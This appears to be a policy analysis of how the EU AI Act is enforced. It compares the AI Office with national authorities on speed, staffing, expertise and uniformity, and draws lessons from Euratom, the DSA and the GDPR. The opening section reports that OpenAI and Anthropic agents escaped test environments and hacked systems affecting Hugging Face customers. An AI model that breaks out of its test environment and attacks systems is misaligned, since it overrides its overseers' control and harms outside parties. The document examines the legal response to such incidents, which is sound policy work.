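Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act very clearly does not apply to development and testing. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, he calls it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape from a test as putting it into service. The Act's wording supports him, because a company puts a system into service by supplying it for its intended purpose, and nobody intended these agents to hack anyone.

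An anonymous Commission official gave Euronews a different reading, saying that the AI Office would not enforce the Act during testing but that the Act would become enforceable if a model escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission reportedly compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The OpenAI incident affected Hugging Face customers in the EU.

This comparison is a good argument for having such a rule, but it does not show that Article 2(8) contains one. The article does exclude testing in real-world conditions from the exemption, as *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny* explains. But the agents reached the real world by accident, which hardly fits the Act's definition of such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data.

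The Commission has two better arguments. The first is that some duties begin before release. Providers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, which would make little sense if the Act did not cover anything before release. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks also applies throughout a model's life, from the start of its main training run. Bloomberg's sources similarly suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A company could reply that guidelines do not bind the Court of Justice and cannot narrow an exemption in the Act.

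The other argument is that the exemption covers only testing before a model's release, so it would not apply to tests of a model already on the EU market. Faisal lists the Anthropic models as Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased internal model. If Anthropic ran any of the three tests on a model it had already released, the Commission could pursue that incident without relying on the escape.

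No court has ruled on the question, so the first case could turn into a long dispute about jurisdiction. The two companies have answered the AI Office's questions, which only postpones that dispute. A national authority would have no advantage, because the same exemption would bind it. National police have more freedom because the exemption does not make hacking legal, and they can investigate it under criminal law whatever the AI Act covers.

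### From opening a case to deciding it

The Digital Services Act is a useful guide to how quickly the Commission acts, because the Commission alone enforces that law's special duties for the largest platforms. Those duties began to apply to the social network X in late August 2023. The Commission sent X a first request for information on 12 October and opened formal proceedings on 18 December, less than four months after the duties began. In its first four months, the AI Office has therefore been only slightly slower than the Commission was with X.

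The Commission published preliminary findings against X on 12 July 2024. It objected that the blue tick, which users could buy, misled others about who had verified an account, that X's archive of advertisements was poor, and that X obstructed researchers who wanted public data. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million on these three points. The other part of the case, about illegal content and manipulation, was still open that day.

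The Commission collected enough evidence for its preliminary findings in less than seven months, but took almost 17 more to turn them into a decision. A company has the right to see the file and answer the objections during this period, and it would have similar rights before a national authority. Those rights cannot explain the whole delay. The conduct was visible to anyone who used the site, so the facts were simpler than they would be in a case about how an AI model works internally.

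The table sets the X case beside four other results.

| Case | Enforcer | Start | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, emergency order | Italian data protection authority | Data leak, 20 March 2023 | Order to stop using Italians' data, 30 March 2023 | 10 days |
| TikTok Lite | Commission | Case opened, 22 April 2024 | Binding commitments, 5 August 2024 | 105 days |
| ChatGPT, final decision | Italian data protection authority | Emergency order, 30 March 2023 | €15 million fine, December 2024 | Almost 21 months |
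| X | Commission | Case opened, 18 December 2023 | €120 million fine, 5 December 2025 | Almost 2 years |
| Google's shopping service | Commission | Case opened, November 2010 | €2.4 billion fine, June 2017 | 6 years 7 months |

These cases suggest that speed depends more on the type of result than on whether the authority is central or national. Both enforcers acted within months when they needed only an emergency order or the company's consent, and both took far longer to impose a fine. However, these are well-known cases rather than a random sample, and their timelines start from different events.

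The TikTok Lite app paid users in vouchers for watching videos. The Commission feared that the app was addictive, especially for children, and threatened to suspend the reward scheme. TikTok withdrew the scheme from the EU and promised not to bring it back, and the Commission made the promise binding. Binding commitments are probably also the quickest way to get a lasting result under the AI Act, if the provider cooperates.

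The closest comparison for an unwilling provider is a dispute over WhatsApp. In late 2025 Meta introduced terms that shut rival AI chatbots out of the service. The Italian competition authority began considering emergency measures in late November and in December ordered Meta to suspend the terms in Italy. The Commission opened its own case for the other countries on 4 December, but by February 2026 it had only told Meta that it intended to order interim measures. The Italian authority had a head start because it had been investigating Meta's AI service since July 2025. Its order also protected only the Italian market, while a Commission order would have covered nearly all of the European Economic Area.

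A legal deadline can speed up a central enforcer, but only to a limited extent. The Digital Markets Act asks the Commission to try to decide within 12 months of opening a case. The Commission took 13 months to fine Apple and Meta, even with the delay after the American tariff threats. Google's fine took longer. Soares reports that by the end of July 2026 the Commission had announced a fine of €890 million under that law, more than two years after it opened its first cases against the company. The AI Act sets no target for deciding a case against a model provider.

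### When everything goes to one office

EU competition law is the best evidence of what happens when a central authority receives too many cases. The founding treaty banned agreements that restrict competition, but allowed exemptions for those that bring enough benefit to consumers. From 1962, Regulation 17 gave the Commission alone the power to grant exemptions. A company that wanted one had to notify the Commission of its agreement and wait for an answer.

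By 1967 about 37,000 agreements were awaiting review. The Commission could not examine each one, so it issued block exemptions, which approved whole categories of agreements, such as certain contracts between a manufacturer and its exclusive dealers. For many of the rest it sent comfort letters, which told a company that the Commission saw no reason to act. The letters were quicker than formal decisions, but they did not bind national courts, so a company might wait a long time for an answer and still be unsure of its legal position.

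Regulation 1/2003 ended this system on 1 May 2004. Companies now judge for themselves whether their agreements qualify for an exemption, and the Commission, national authorities and national courts can all apply the exemption rule. In the following decade, national authorities took about 85% of the decisions under the EU's competition rules.

The reform reduced the Commission's backlog partly by sharing work with national authorities and partly by abolishing notification, so that companies no longer had to wait for permission. Abolishing notification alone could have removed much of the backlog, but the Commission needed national authorities to investigate the many local cases that companies would no longer notify. The reform did little to speed up the Commission's largest cases, as Google's shopping case shows.

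The AI Office is in a better position than the Commission was in the 1960s, because there are few providers and they can release their models without waiting for its approval. But if 30 replies to the August requests each took one person three weeks, a team of ten would need nine weeks to handle them, doing nothing else. An incident like the one at Hugging Face would need the same staff.

Supervising AI systems could overload the office more easily than supervising models. The AI Omnibus has already widened the range of systems the office supervises, and the office must also handle requests from national authorities and complaints from the public. If it also had to supervise every AI tool for recruitment or exam grading in Europe, it might well develop a backlog like the one under Regulation 17.

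### Which delay each arrangement shortens

Central enforcement takes less time to set up, because one institution can prepare while 27 governments are still passing laws. Regulators can also start questioning a large developer sooner after its report, since one office can act on behalf of the whole EU.

National authorities are more likely than a central one to notice a local problem early, and Italy's two orders show that a determined national authority can also be the first to take emergency measures. This advantage is less reliable than that of central enforcement because it depends on which country's authority takes an interest. Cross-border data protection cases, in which national authorities have to work together, have often taken years to decide.

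Neither arrangement has made contested final decisions quick. Sharing cases prevents a queue, but each case still has to go through the same stages. Legislators can shorten a stage by setting a deadline for it. The Euratom Treaty, for example, gives a judge three days to rule on a refused inspection. The AI Act gives the AI Office a deadline for answering a national authority's request, but none for deciding the case.

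## Who has the expertise to inspect?

Few people have the skills to test an advanced model or check a laboratory's security, so Europe can use them best in one shared team. Judging a recruitment tool or a medical device in use depends more on knowing the workplace or the clinic, so regulators who already supervise those sectors are well suited to do it. The AI Office has started to build the shared team, but it is small for its task.

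### What an inspector has to know

To test whether a new model could help someone break into a power company's network, the AI Office's testers would need realistic practice networks whose solutions were not in the model's training data. They would also have to give the model suitable software and enough computing time, because a model that fails with poor tools may succeed with better ones. A security specialist would then have to judge whether success on the practice network would carry over to a real one. A test of biological risks would require a biologist.

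The testers also need to know statistics. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten has about a 12% chance of failing 20 times in a row. Twenty failures are therefore weak evidence that the model is harmless, since an attacker can keep trying.

Inspecting laboratory security requires a different kind of specialist. Inspectors have to find out who can copy a model's weights, whether a former employee's password still works and whether test environments are cut off from the internet. The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents of July 2026 began with failures to isolate test environments. A good inspector tries to get in as an intruder would, because a well-written security policy is little evidence that a laboratory is secure. Inspectors must also be trustworthy, because a list of a developer's weak points would be valuable to a thief.

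One central team would suit both tasks better than 27 national ones, because few people can do them and few companies need the checks. Someone who has tested five developers' models is more likely to notice that a sixth developer's own tests were too easy. National teams would each need their own computing power to test the same models, and each would hold another copy of the same secrets.

A recruitment tool raises different questions. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs at a hospital, and the tool shortlists 200 men and 150 women. A statistician can show that chance alone would produce a gap this large only about once in 300 times. But the gap might come from a requirement for night-shift experience, and someone then has to decide whether the job needs it. A labour inspector who knows the country's employment law and has visited hospitals can answer that question much better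 than an expert on model testing.

Medical devices are similar. An AI tool that finds tumours reliably in its maker's trials may miss more of them in a hospital with older scanners, or doctors may start to ignore it because it raises too many false alarms. A device regulator already receives incident reports from hospitals and employs people who can interpret them.

These regulators still need some technical help, for example to check a maker's explanation of why its tool behaves differently for two groups. The AI Office also needs some knowledge of workplaces and schools for the systems it supervises, such as a recruitment tool that a model developer sells.

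### How many people the AI Office has

Published staff numbers differ mainly because they count different groups. Before the enforcement powers began in August 2026, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

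The larger number covers the whole office, much of which does no enforcement. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists six units, four of which deal with robotics, innovation policy, health and uses of AI for the public good. The other two, for regulation and compliance and for AI safety, do most of the enforcement. Together they had 71 people in the summer of 2026, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

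Three figures have circulated for the number of safety staff. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gave 36 in late July. Uuk notes that the New York Times put the unit at about 40 in September. The gap between 36 and the third figure, "over 40", is small enough that departures could explain it, or one source may have counted posts and the other people.

*Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* (McNeil, 2026) describes an "additional 38 people" who would begin monitoring AI companies, but it is unclear who they are. They could be the existing safety unit, misleadingly described as additional, or the figure could refer to new posts, since Politis reports that the Commission expects about 40 more positions in the two enforcement units during 2027. Either way, it would be wrong to add the 38 to the 40 people already in the safety unit and conclude that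 nearly 80 people were testing models in August.

The office started small but has grown quickly. In early 2024 the Commission estimated that the office would need 100 full-time staff, according to the Council of the European Union. In December of that year Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wrote in *Getting serious about AI rules* (2024) that it had about 85, of whom only about 30 worked on the AI Act. He wanted more than 200 people working on the Act within a year. The two enforcement units have since reached about a third of that number.

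*EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that in November 2025 the office wanted another 53 people to handle the centralised enforcement that the AI Omnibus would bring and to run a regulatory sandbox, where companies can try out systems under supervision. The 40 positions expected in 2027 may be part of that request. If the Commission fills all 40 and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111 people.

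### Why hiring is slow

The Commission can take a long time to hire an expert. Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024. Euronews (2025) reported that the post was still empty the following May, when the Commission said it would prefer a European. The Commission had reason to be careful, because in 2023 it had chosen an American, Fiona Scott Morton, as its chief competition economist, and she withdrew after a political backlash. By the time enforcement began, about 20 months after applications closed, it had appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, as lead scientific adviser. He advises on testing and evaluating models.

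Pay and hiring conditions are also obstacles. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* (September 2025) found advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, taxed at low rates, while technical staff at the leading AI companies can earn more than $1 million. Applications take months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Staff normally have to be EU citizens, and there is informal pressure to balance nationalities. They also have to live in Brussels, but many European specialists prefer London, Paris or the United States.

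Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, avoided several of these problems. It can pay more than normal civil service rates and hire people of almost any nationality for many technical roles. In August 2025 it had about 250 staff, around 90 of them technical. Transformer compares the institute's initial £100 million with €46.5 million for the AI Office. The AI Office's money must also cover many tasks besides testing, so the comparison understates its disadvantage. The institute has no law to enforce, so its staff can spend their time on research and tests, which the AI Office's staff must fit around legal work.

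### Are there enough supervisors?

| Body | Staff | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office's safety unit, 2026 | About 40 | The most advanced models, from some of the 30 or more providers that received requests |
| AI Office's two enforcement units, 2026 | 71 | All general-purpose models, the AI systems in the office's charge and guidance on the Act |
| Euratom's inspectors, 2016 | More than 130 | About 700 installations and 1,500 small holders |

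The AI Office has roughly two enforcement staff for each provider that received a request in August, whereas each Euratom inspector covered about five installations. This comparison makes the AI Office look better staffed than it is, because a nuclear plant changes little from one year to the next and its inspectors use methods developed decades ago. An AI developer can release several models in a year, and each may need new tests.

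If half of the safety unit's 40 people tested models in teams of four, and each evaluation took six weeks, the five teams could complete about 40 evaluations a year. That might be enough to examine every important release once, but an incident like the one at Hugging Face could occupy several teams for months and keep them from testing other models.

Pour Demain, a think tank that campaigns for stronger AI safety rules, recommends that the EU AI Office have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. It thinks the staff and budget now projected look inadequate for the enforcement the office will have to do (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Christoph adds two reasons for concern: the Commission's team for the Digital Services Act was larger and could draw on years of competition cases, and the AI Omnibus gives the AI Office more systems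 to supervise without taking any models away.

Eight think tanks repeated the demand for 160 people in an open letter, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), so the letter does not provide eight separate estimates. The AI Office already has more than 140 people, but the recommended 160 would include only those who supervise models. Reaching that number would mean more than doubling the present enforcement units, which have 71 staff, some of whom work on other parts of the Act.

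Whether 160 is the right number depends on how the office plans to work. A staff of 111 might be enough if it mainly reads what providers send and asks follow-up questions, but even 160 could be too few if it tests every major release itself and inspects security. Pour Demain favours the second approach. In November 2026 it joined other groups in signing an open letter to EU leaders. According to Uuk's summary, the signatories objected that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, for example on computing power and test results.

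### Experts from outside

The Scientific Panel gives the AI Office access to specialists it could not hire. The European Commission appointed 60 members in June 2026, the most that its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) allows. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel. The members' experience ranges from advanced AI and engineering to technical auditing, according to the Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew.

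The panel issues alerts about risky models and advises on how to evaluate models and which of them pose systemic risk. If it needs documents from a provider, a third of its members must support the request, and the AI Office then decides within two weeks whether to pass it on. The panel can give independent advice, but it depends on the office it advises for much of its evidence.

The panel is a reserve of advisers and cannot replace permanent staff. Members receive pay only when they work on a task that the AI Office requests, and most presumably have other jobs. A task normally needs three members, so the whole panel could staff 20 tasks at once if every member were free.

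Nationality rules also limit the choice of experts. Each EU country, along with Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, should have between one and three members if it has suitable applicants, and at most 12 of the panel's 60 members can come from elsewhere. These rules help the panel's legitimacy and give small countries a contact on it, but they exclude some strong candidates, since much of the experience with the most advanced models is in the United States and Britain.

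The Commission can also appoint outside experts, from the panel or elsewhere, to test a model on its behalf. Christoph thinks qualified evaluators are even scarcer than the office's own staff. The independence rule reduces the supply further, because people often learn to test advanced models by working for the companies that make them, and a panel member may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their judgement. Relaxing this rule would bring in more skill, but a provider facing a fine would object if a competitor had paid the evaluator.

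ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, helps the Commission with cybersecurity. Pisonero Hernández reports that Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. This is useful experience, but access offered by a developer is different from access the Commission can demand.

### What national authorities can do

The AI Act requires national authorities to have enough permanent staff with a deep understanding of AI, data, cybersecurity and fundamental rights. Governments must report on these resources to the Commission every two years. Giving just one AI specialist to each of the roughly 2,000 authorities on the Commission's first list would take about 50 times as many people as the AI Office has in its safety unit.

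Few of these bodies are likely to have such a specialist. CMS notes that they include the Greek recycling agency and a regional inspectorate in Madeira. All of them can demand the source code of a high-risk system within their remit if the documents and data are not enough to assess it, but CMS doubts that most could interpret it. The firm advises companies that would rather keep their code private, but its doubt is sound, because even an expert learns little about a trained model's behaviour by reading code. An authority that cannot read code can still test a recruitment tool by giving it applications that differ only in the applicant's sex or age.

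France relies on existing regulators to oversee AI. The law firm Goodwin (2025) expects the regulators' deep knowledge of their industries to produce technically sound rules, but it also expects delays because each authority has to develop its own AI expertise.

Some countries are reducing this duplication by building a shared team at national level. Spain's draft law would make its AI supervision agency responsible for most of the prohibitions, several groups of high-risk uses and all the transparency duties. Italy has made its cybersecurity agency the main authority, and Germany has chosen its network regulator. With a shared team, a labour inspectorate could borrow a data scientist from the national agency for a few weeks and still make the decision itself.

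Experienced national regulators can also be larger than the AI Office. Ireland's data protection authority had 251 staff in 2025, up from 213 in early 2024, according to Euronews (2025). It had already ordered Meta to halt an AI tool over the use of personal data in training. But it received more than 11,000 new cases in a year, so only a small part of its staff could have worked on AI.

A national authority that lacks expertise can ask the Scientific Panel for help. The authority sends the AI Office a request, stating the purpose and showing why the help is necessary and proportionate. The office has two weeks to answer once the request is complete, and must give reasons if it refuses. If it agrees, the Commission appoints a lead expert and two contributors.

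The arrangement gives a small country access to experts it could not employ itself, but the AI Office controls the queue of requests and has to consider the panel's capacity and fair access for all member states. The panel can take on only about 20 tasks at a time, so an authority asking about a local recruitment tool could easily lose out to an urgent case about an advanced model. The panel also concentrates on general-purpose models, so its members may know less about recruitment than the authority.

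### How Euratom trains its inspectors

Euratom trains inspectors after hiring them, so recruits need not already be experts. The European Commission's 2026 vacancy notice for a Euratom inspector asks for a technical or scientific background and some related experience. The minimum qualification is a post-secondary diploma, or a secondary diploma and three years of relevant work. Recruits learn the rest through training, shadowing and mentoring, and must pass a nine-month probation.

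Candidates also need security vetting, which involves their national government, and a medical check for work around radiation. Once trained, they must carry out a minimum number of inspections a year and sometimes join teams at other kinds of plant. This keeps their skills current and helps them apply what they learn at one site to the next.

The inspectors can start as beginners because specialists have turned much of the difficult science into standard procedures. The Joint Research Centre, which built the tool for reviewing camera footage described earlier, also develops measuring equipment, trains inspectors and analyses nuclear samples. An inspector can take a reliable sample of uranium powder without knowing how to design the instrument that measures it.

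The Joint Research Centre helps to run the Scientific Panel's secretariat, but the AI Office has no methods as settled as Euratom's to teach its staff. Nobody has a test for dangerous AI abilities that is as dependable as weighing a drum of nuclear material, so for now the office needs people who can invent tests as well as carry them out. AI companies pay the most for these people. If researchers develop standard tests, the office could train more of its own staff, as Euratom does, and worry less about salaries.

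### What Britain had to replace

Britain's departure from Euratom is the best available evidence of what a country must do when it loses access to a shared inspectorate. In March 2017 the government gave notice that it would leave. The Office for Nuclear Regulation already inspected British plants for safety and security, but its small safeguards team mainly supported checks by the Commission and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

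The office had to recruit and train its own safeguards inspectors. It also had to build a computer system to receive operators' accounts and prepare the reports that Britain owes the International Atomic Energy Agency. The set-up cost the government millions of pounds. Under its withdrawal agreement with the EU, Britain also had to pay for the safeguards equipment that Euratom left at British sites.

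Time was the greater difficulty. Britain originally planned to leave in March 2019. In October 2017 Mina Golshan, a senior official at the Office for Nuclear Regulation, told members of Parliament that the office could meet Britain's international obligations by then but could not match Euratom's standards on the first day. The transition period gave the office another 21 months, and it took over from Euratom at the end of 2020, three years and nine months after the government gave notice.

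The delay arose partly because Britain needed a new law and new international agreements as well as expertise. But Britain also had one of Europe's largest nuclear industries and an experienced regulator, and it inherited the cameras and decades of accounts from Euratom. A country with one power station would need much of the same software and training to inspect far less material. A national AI team that took as long to build would start work several generations of models after its government decided to set it up.

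### Does a central team drain the national ones?

National authorities have reason to worry that a central inspectorate would hire their best people. The AI Office cannot match the pay of AI companies, but Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Transformer that its salaries would be good in almost any other sector in any member state. A labour inspectorate with one data scientist could well lose that person to the AI Office.

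The few known cases suggest that the AI Office competes for staff mainly with universities, companies and other specialist institutes. The early recruits to its safety unit whom Transformer names came from Oxford, the research institute RAND, Google and Britain's AI Security Institute. At least two people had left the office for the British institute by September 2025. As the office hires more people to supervise AI systems, it may also compete more with national market surveillance authorities, which need many of the same skills.

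The loss would also vary by country. If all 40 of the new posts planned for 2027 went to people from national authorities, each member state would lose one or two on average. Germany would be little affected, but a small country might lose its whole team. Secondments would reduce the harm, because national experts who work in Brussels for two or three years can take what they learn back home. The panel would also do less harm than permanent hiring, since its members can keep their existing jobs.

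If model testing were left to national authorities, small countries could still lose their specialists to a larger neighbour or a private company. The 27 governments would also be bidding against one another for the same few people. A central team at least lets a small country use the results of tests it could not have carried out itself. But the country still needs someone who can understand those results and apply them to the tool they are inspecting, so the EU would have to pay for national training as well as posts in Brussels.

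## Does central enforcement make the rules more uniform?

Central enforcement means that one authority interprets a rule, which helps uniformity most where the text is vague. It does less to ensure that firms get equal attention, because the authority still has to choose which firms to question and how closely.

"Uniform" can mean three things. The rules are uniform if the same text binds every firm. Interpretation is uniform if the authorities agree on what that text means. Enforcement intensity is uniform if an authority is about as likely to find and punish a breach in one country as in another.

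The AI Act secures only the first of these by itself. It is a regulation, so it binds firms directly, without a national law to repeat its rules. *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (Lynch and Davis, 2026), a briefing for the Irish parliament, explains that the duties of providers and deployers were already part of Irish law. Ireland's bill only had to name the enforcers and give them powers. Even the common text leaves some choices to governments, which write their own penalty rules below the Act's maximum fines and decide how far to fine public bodies. Ireland has added criminal penalties, which another country may not have.

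Interpretation is harder to align. The Act exempts some sensitive systems from the high-risk duties if they perform only a narrow procedural task. A Dutch authority might see a tool that sorts job applications by qualification as clerical help, while a Spanish one might see it as a first round of selection. Even if they agreed, the Dutch authority might check 50 such tools a year and the Spanish one five.

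### Three national designs

Spain was the first member state to set up a specialised AI agency, AESIA, but the preamble of the government's bill, Congreso de los Diputados' *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026), describes the country's market surveillance as decentralised. The data protection authority would supervise AI for border management and biometric identification, the judges' governing council would supervise AI in the courts, and financial supervisors would cover AI in their sector. AESIA would handle the remaining cases. It could also temporarily take over from a product regulator that reported a lack of resources. That could make enforcement more even, but only if regulators are willing to report that they lack resources.

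Germany's law, in force since 29 July 2026, makes the telecoms and energy regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, responsible for AI in areas such as employment, education and critical infrastructure, while the financial supervisor and the media authorities remain responsible for their own fields. According to the Bundesnetzagentur (2026), a central team will help the other authorities with complex decisions and coordinate their work. Germany's 16 federal states may transfer their own AI supervisory powers to the Bundesnetzagentur but do not have to, so interpretation of the rules could vary even within Germany.

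Ireland relies on existing regulators. Its list of 15 authorities includes the central bank, the railway regulator, the health service and the Workplace Relations Commission, which handles employment disputes. A new AI Office of Ireland will coordinate them, support joint investigations and help them find technical experts. A minister can direct the office to follow government policy on AI in some of its work, but not when it coordinates other regulators or deals with fines. The Irish parliament passed the law without amendment, and it will take effect when the minister orders it, according to Matheson's *Irish Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 signed into law* (2026).

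| | Spain | Germany | Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal position | Bill before parliament in June 2026 | Law in force since July 2026 | Authorities named in 2025; 2026 law starts by ministerial order |
| Recruitment tool | AESIA | Bundesnetzagentur | Probably the Workplace Relations Commission |
| Bank's own credit-scoring tool | Financial supervisor | Financial supervisor | Central bank |
| Coordinator | AESIA | Bundesnetzagentur | AI Office of Ireland |

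The three designs are more alike than one would expect from their labels. A bank would deal with its usual supervisor in all three countries, partly because the AI Act points to that supervisor. The seller of a recruitment tool would notice more difference between countries, because a workplace body may look first for discrimination, while a telecoms regulator may start with the technical documents.

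Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025), in *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act*, set out the Irish government's choice between a single authority and sector bodies. A single authority could build up expertise that applies across sectors and spare firms inconsistent answers from different regulators. Sector bodies know their fields better but are harder to coordinate. All three countries have ended up with a mixture, so a company selling the same tool in all three will still have to learn which regulator is responsible for what in each.

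Under the Act, national authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as ombudsmen and equality bodies, can also demand documents about high-risk systems. CMS counts 208 of these authorities, from one each in Hungary and Latvia to 20 each in Belgium, Germany and Spain. A country with 20 will not necessarily be stricter, since some countries divide this work among more offices.

### How one country's decision can bind the rest

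The mildest way to align these authorities is discussion. The European AI Board has a standing group in which market surveillance authorities can compare cases, but the Board cannot overrule any of them. The Commission also publishes guidelines, including some on the Act's prohibitions. Guidelines settle many easy questions with little effort, although courts can disagree with them.

Under Article 74, national authorities and the Commission can also propose joint investigations of types of high-risk system that present a serious risk in at least two member states. The AI Office helps to coordinate them. Officials who have examined the same evidence are more likely to reach the same conclusion, but participation is voluntary.

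Articles 79 to 81 go further, because they can extend one country's measure to the whole Union. Suppose a Spanish firm sells software that listens to call-centre workers and scores their mood. The Act bans systems that infer emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The Dutch authority thinks the software breaks the ban. The firm replies that the software detects tiredness, a physical state that the Act does not count as an emotion.

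The Dutch authority first evaluates the software. If it finds a breach, it tells the firm to correct, withdraw or recall the software, normally within 15 working days. If the problem goes beyond the Netherlands, it also informs the Commission and the other member states. The firm must then fix the problem everywhere in the Union it has sold the software. If the firm does not, the Dutch authority can restrict or ban the software on the Dutch market and notify the Commission and the other member states, as the European Commission's *Article 79* sets out.

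The other authorities now have 30 days to object, rather than the three months allowed for other breaches, because the case concerns a prohibited practice. If neither they nor the Commission objects, the Dutch measure counts as justified and all 27 member states must take suitable measures on their own markets. A decision by one authority out of around 2,000 can therefore lead to action across the EU without the others' explicit approval.

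If the Spanish authority objects, the Commission consults the Dutch authority and the firm, then decides whether the measure is justified. It has 60 days from the Dutch notification for a prohibited practice and six months for anything else. With a notification on 1 March, the decision on the call-centre software would be due on 30 April, or on 1 September if the case did not involve a prohibited practice. Under the European Commission's *Article 81*, every member state must restrict the software if the Commission agrees with the Dutch authority, and the Dutch authority must withdraw its measure if the Commission does not. The article has no rule for a late decision.

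Article 80 covers providers that classify their own systems as not high-risk, such as the seller of the tool that sorts job applications. An authority that disagrees can make the provider comply with the high-risk duties. If the provider refuses, the steps for contesting a measure also apply, so even a narrow classification question could reach the Commission.

CMS hopes the procedure will resolve most differences between authorities, but expects some unpredictability in the first years. The procedure is a strong remedy when an authority is too strict, because anyone who thinks so can object, but a weak one when an authority is too lenient. If no authority acts against the call-centre software, for example, there is no measure to contest. A country also cannot use Article 81 to challenge the size of another country's fine.

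A lenient home country cannot shield a firm, however, because the Dutch authority does not need Spain's permission to act in the Netherlands.

### What data protection shows

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018, so it offers the longest record of national authorities enforcing one digital law against the same large companies. Under its lead-authority rule, a company normally answers to the authority in its home country instead of facing 27 parallel investigations. As a result, most of the largest cases went to Ireland, where Google, Meta, Apple, TikTok and LinkedIn have their European headquarters.

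The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If they cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board settles the dispute by vote, and the lead authority has to adopt a final decision that follows the Board's ruling.

Three early disputes show how much difference the Board could make.

| Case | Irish draft | Result after the Board's ruling | Time to announcement |
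|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp's information to users | Fine of €30–50 million | €225 million, September 2021 | 2 years 9 months from opening |
| Legal basis for Facebook and Instagram advertising | Meta could rely on its contract with users | Meta could not; €390 million, January 2023 | 4 years 7 months from complaints |
| Facebook's data transfers to the United States | Order to suspend transfers, without a fine | Order and €1.2 billion, May 2023 | 2 years 9 months from opening |

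In each case the Irish authority and the Board considered the same facts and the same law, but the WhatsApp fine ended up at least four and a half times as high as the Irish authority had proposed. Without the Board, then, a company's treatment would have depended heavily on where it had its headquarters. The Board can also tell a national authority to investigate further. When it told the Irish authority to do so with Meta, the authority sued, and the EU's General Court ruled against the authority in January 2025.

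Some of the criticism of Ireland is now out of date. In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, said that 98% of the major cross-border cases referred to Ireland were unresolved. Ireland has since imposed most of the largest fines. By January 2026 its fines totalled about €4 billion, out of roughly €7 billion for all authorities, according to a survey by the law firm DLA Piper. Much of the Irish total remains unpaid while companies appeal. The total is also a poor measure of how intensively Ireland enforces the rules in ordinary cases, since a handful of decisions against very large companies account for most of it.

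The authorities appear to disagree less than they did. Nobody objected to the Irish drafts that led to fines of €310 million for LinkedIn in October 2024 and €530 million for TikTok in May 2025. Perhaps the Irish authority learned from the Board's rulings what its counterparts would accept. The length of investigations has improved much less. The LinkedIn investigation took more than six years and the TikTok one more than three and a half.

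The EU has responded with Regulation 2025/2518, which sets common procedures for cross-border GDPR cases. It applies to cases that start from 2 April 2027, so it has not yet shortened any. Authorities in every country will use the same test for admitting a complaint, and both sides will have the right to see preliminary findings. Ordinary investigations should finish within 15 months and simpler ones within 12, according to eucrim's *New Regulation Speeds Up Handling of Cross-Border GDPR Complaints*. The political agreement behind the regulation allowed up to 12 more months in complex cases, according to Eubelius' *New European GDPR procedural rules for cross-border cases on the way*.

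Even with a full extension, an investigation like LinkedIn's would have to finish within 27 months. But a deadline would not make authorities equally willing to start a case. The regulation also does not cover purely domestic cases, according to Matheson's *New era for cross border GDPR enforcement*. It will therefore do little to even out the numbers of national fines mentioned earlier, to the extent that domestic cases explain the differences.

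Under the AI Act, unlike the GDPR, no single country leads every case against a firm, so a slow authority cannot hold up the others. But the Act does less to correct lenient authorities. The GDPR's Board can turn a lenient draft decision into a strict one, whereas the Commission can only approve or reject a measure that a country has already taken.

### Does one enforcer treat firms alike?

Euratom has one inspectorate and one regulation, but its inspections differ from plant to plant. The Commission tailors the checks to each plant's building and material in a decision known as the plant's particular safeguard provisions.

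Treating plants equally can require inspecting some more than others. In the earlier example of the fuel factory, the material balance had a standard deviation of 95 kilograms. Suppose a second factory has better scales and a standard deviation of 50 kilograms, and inspectors investigate any gap above three standard deviations. The balance alone would reveal a theft of 300 kilograms about 56% of the time at the first factory and more than 99% of the time at the second. To have the same chance of catching a thief at both, inspectors would have to count and measure more at the first factory.

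Outsiders cannot easily check whether the Commission achieves this, because it does not generally publish its decisions for individual plants. Its sanctions are public but too rare to show a pattern. The company at Lingen spent four months under administration after sending uranium abroad by mistake. Sellafield's operator received only a warning, the mildest sanction, in 2006 for failings in its accounts, although inspectors had been unable to verify one of the site's ponds for years. An administrator could hardly have made that pond safe, which may explain the milder sanction, but so may a reluctance to punish a state-owned company. Two cases are too few to show which explanation is right.

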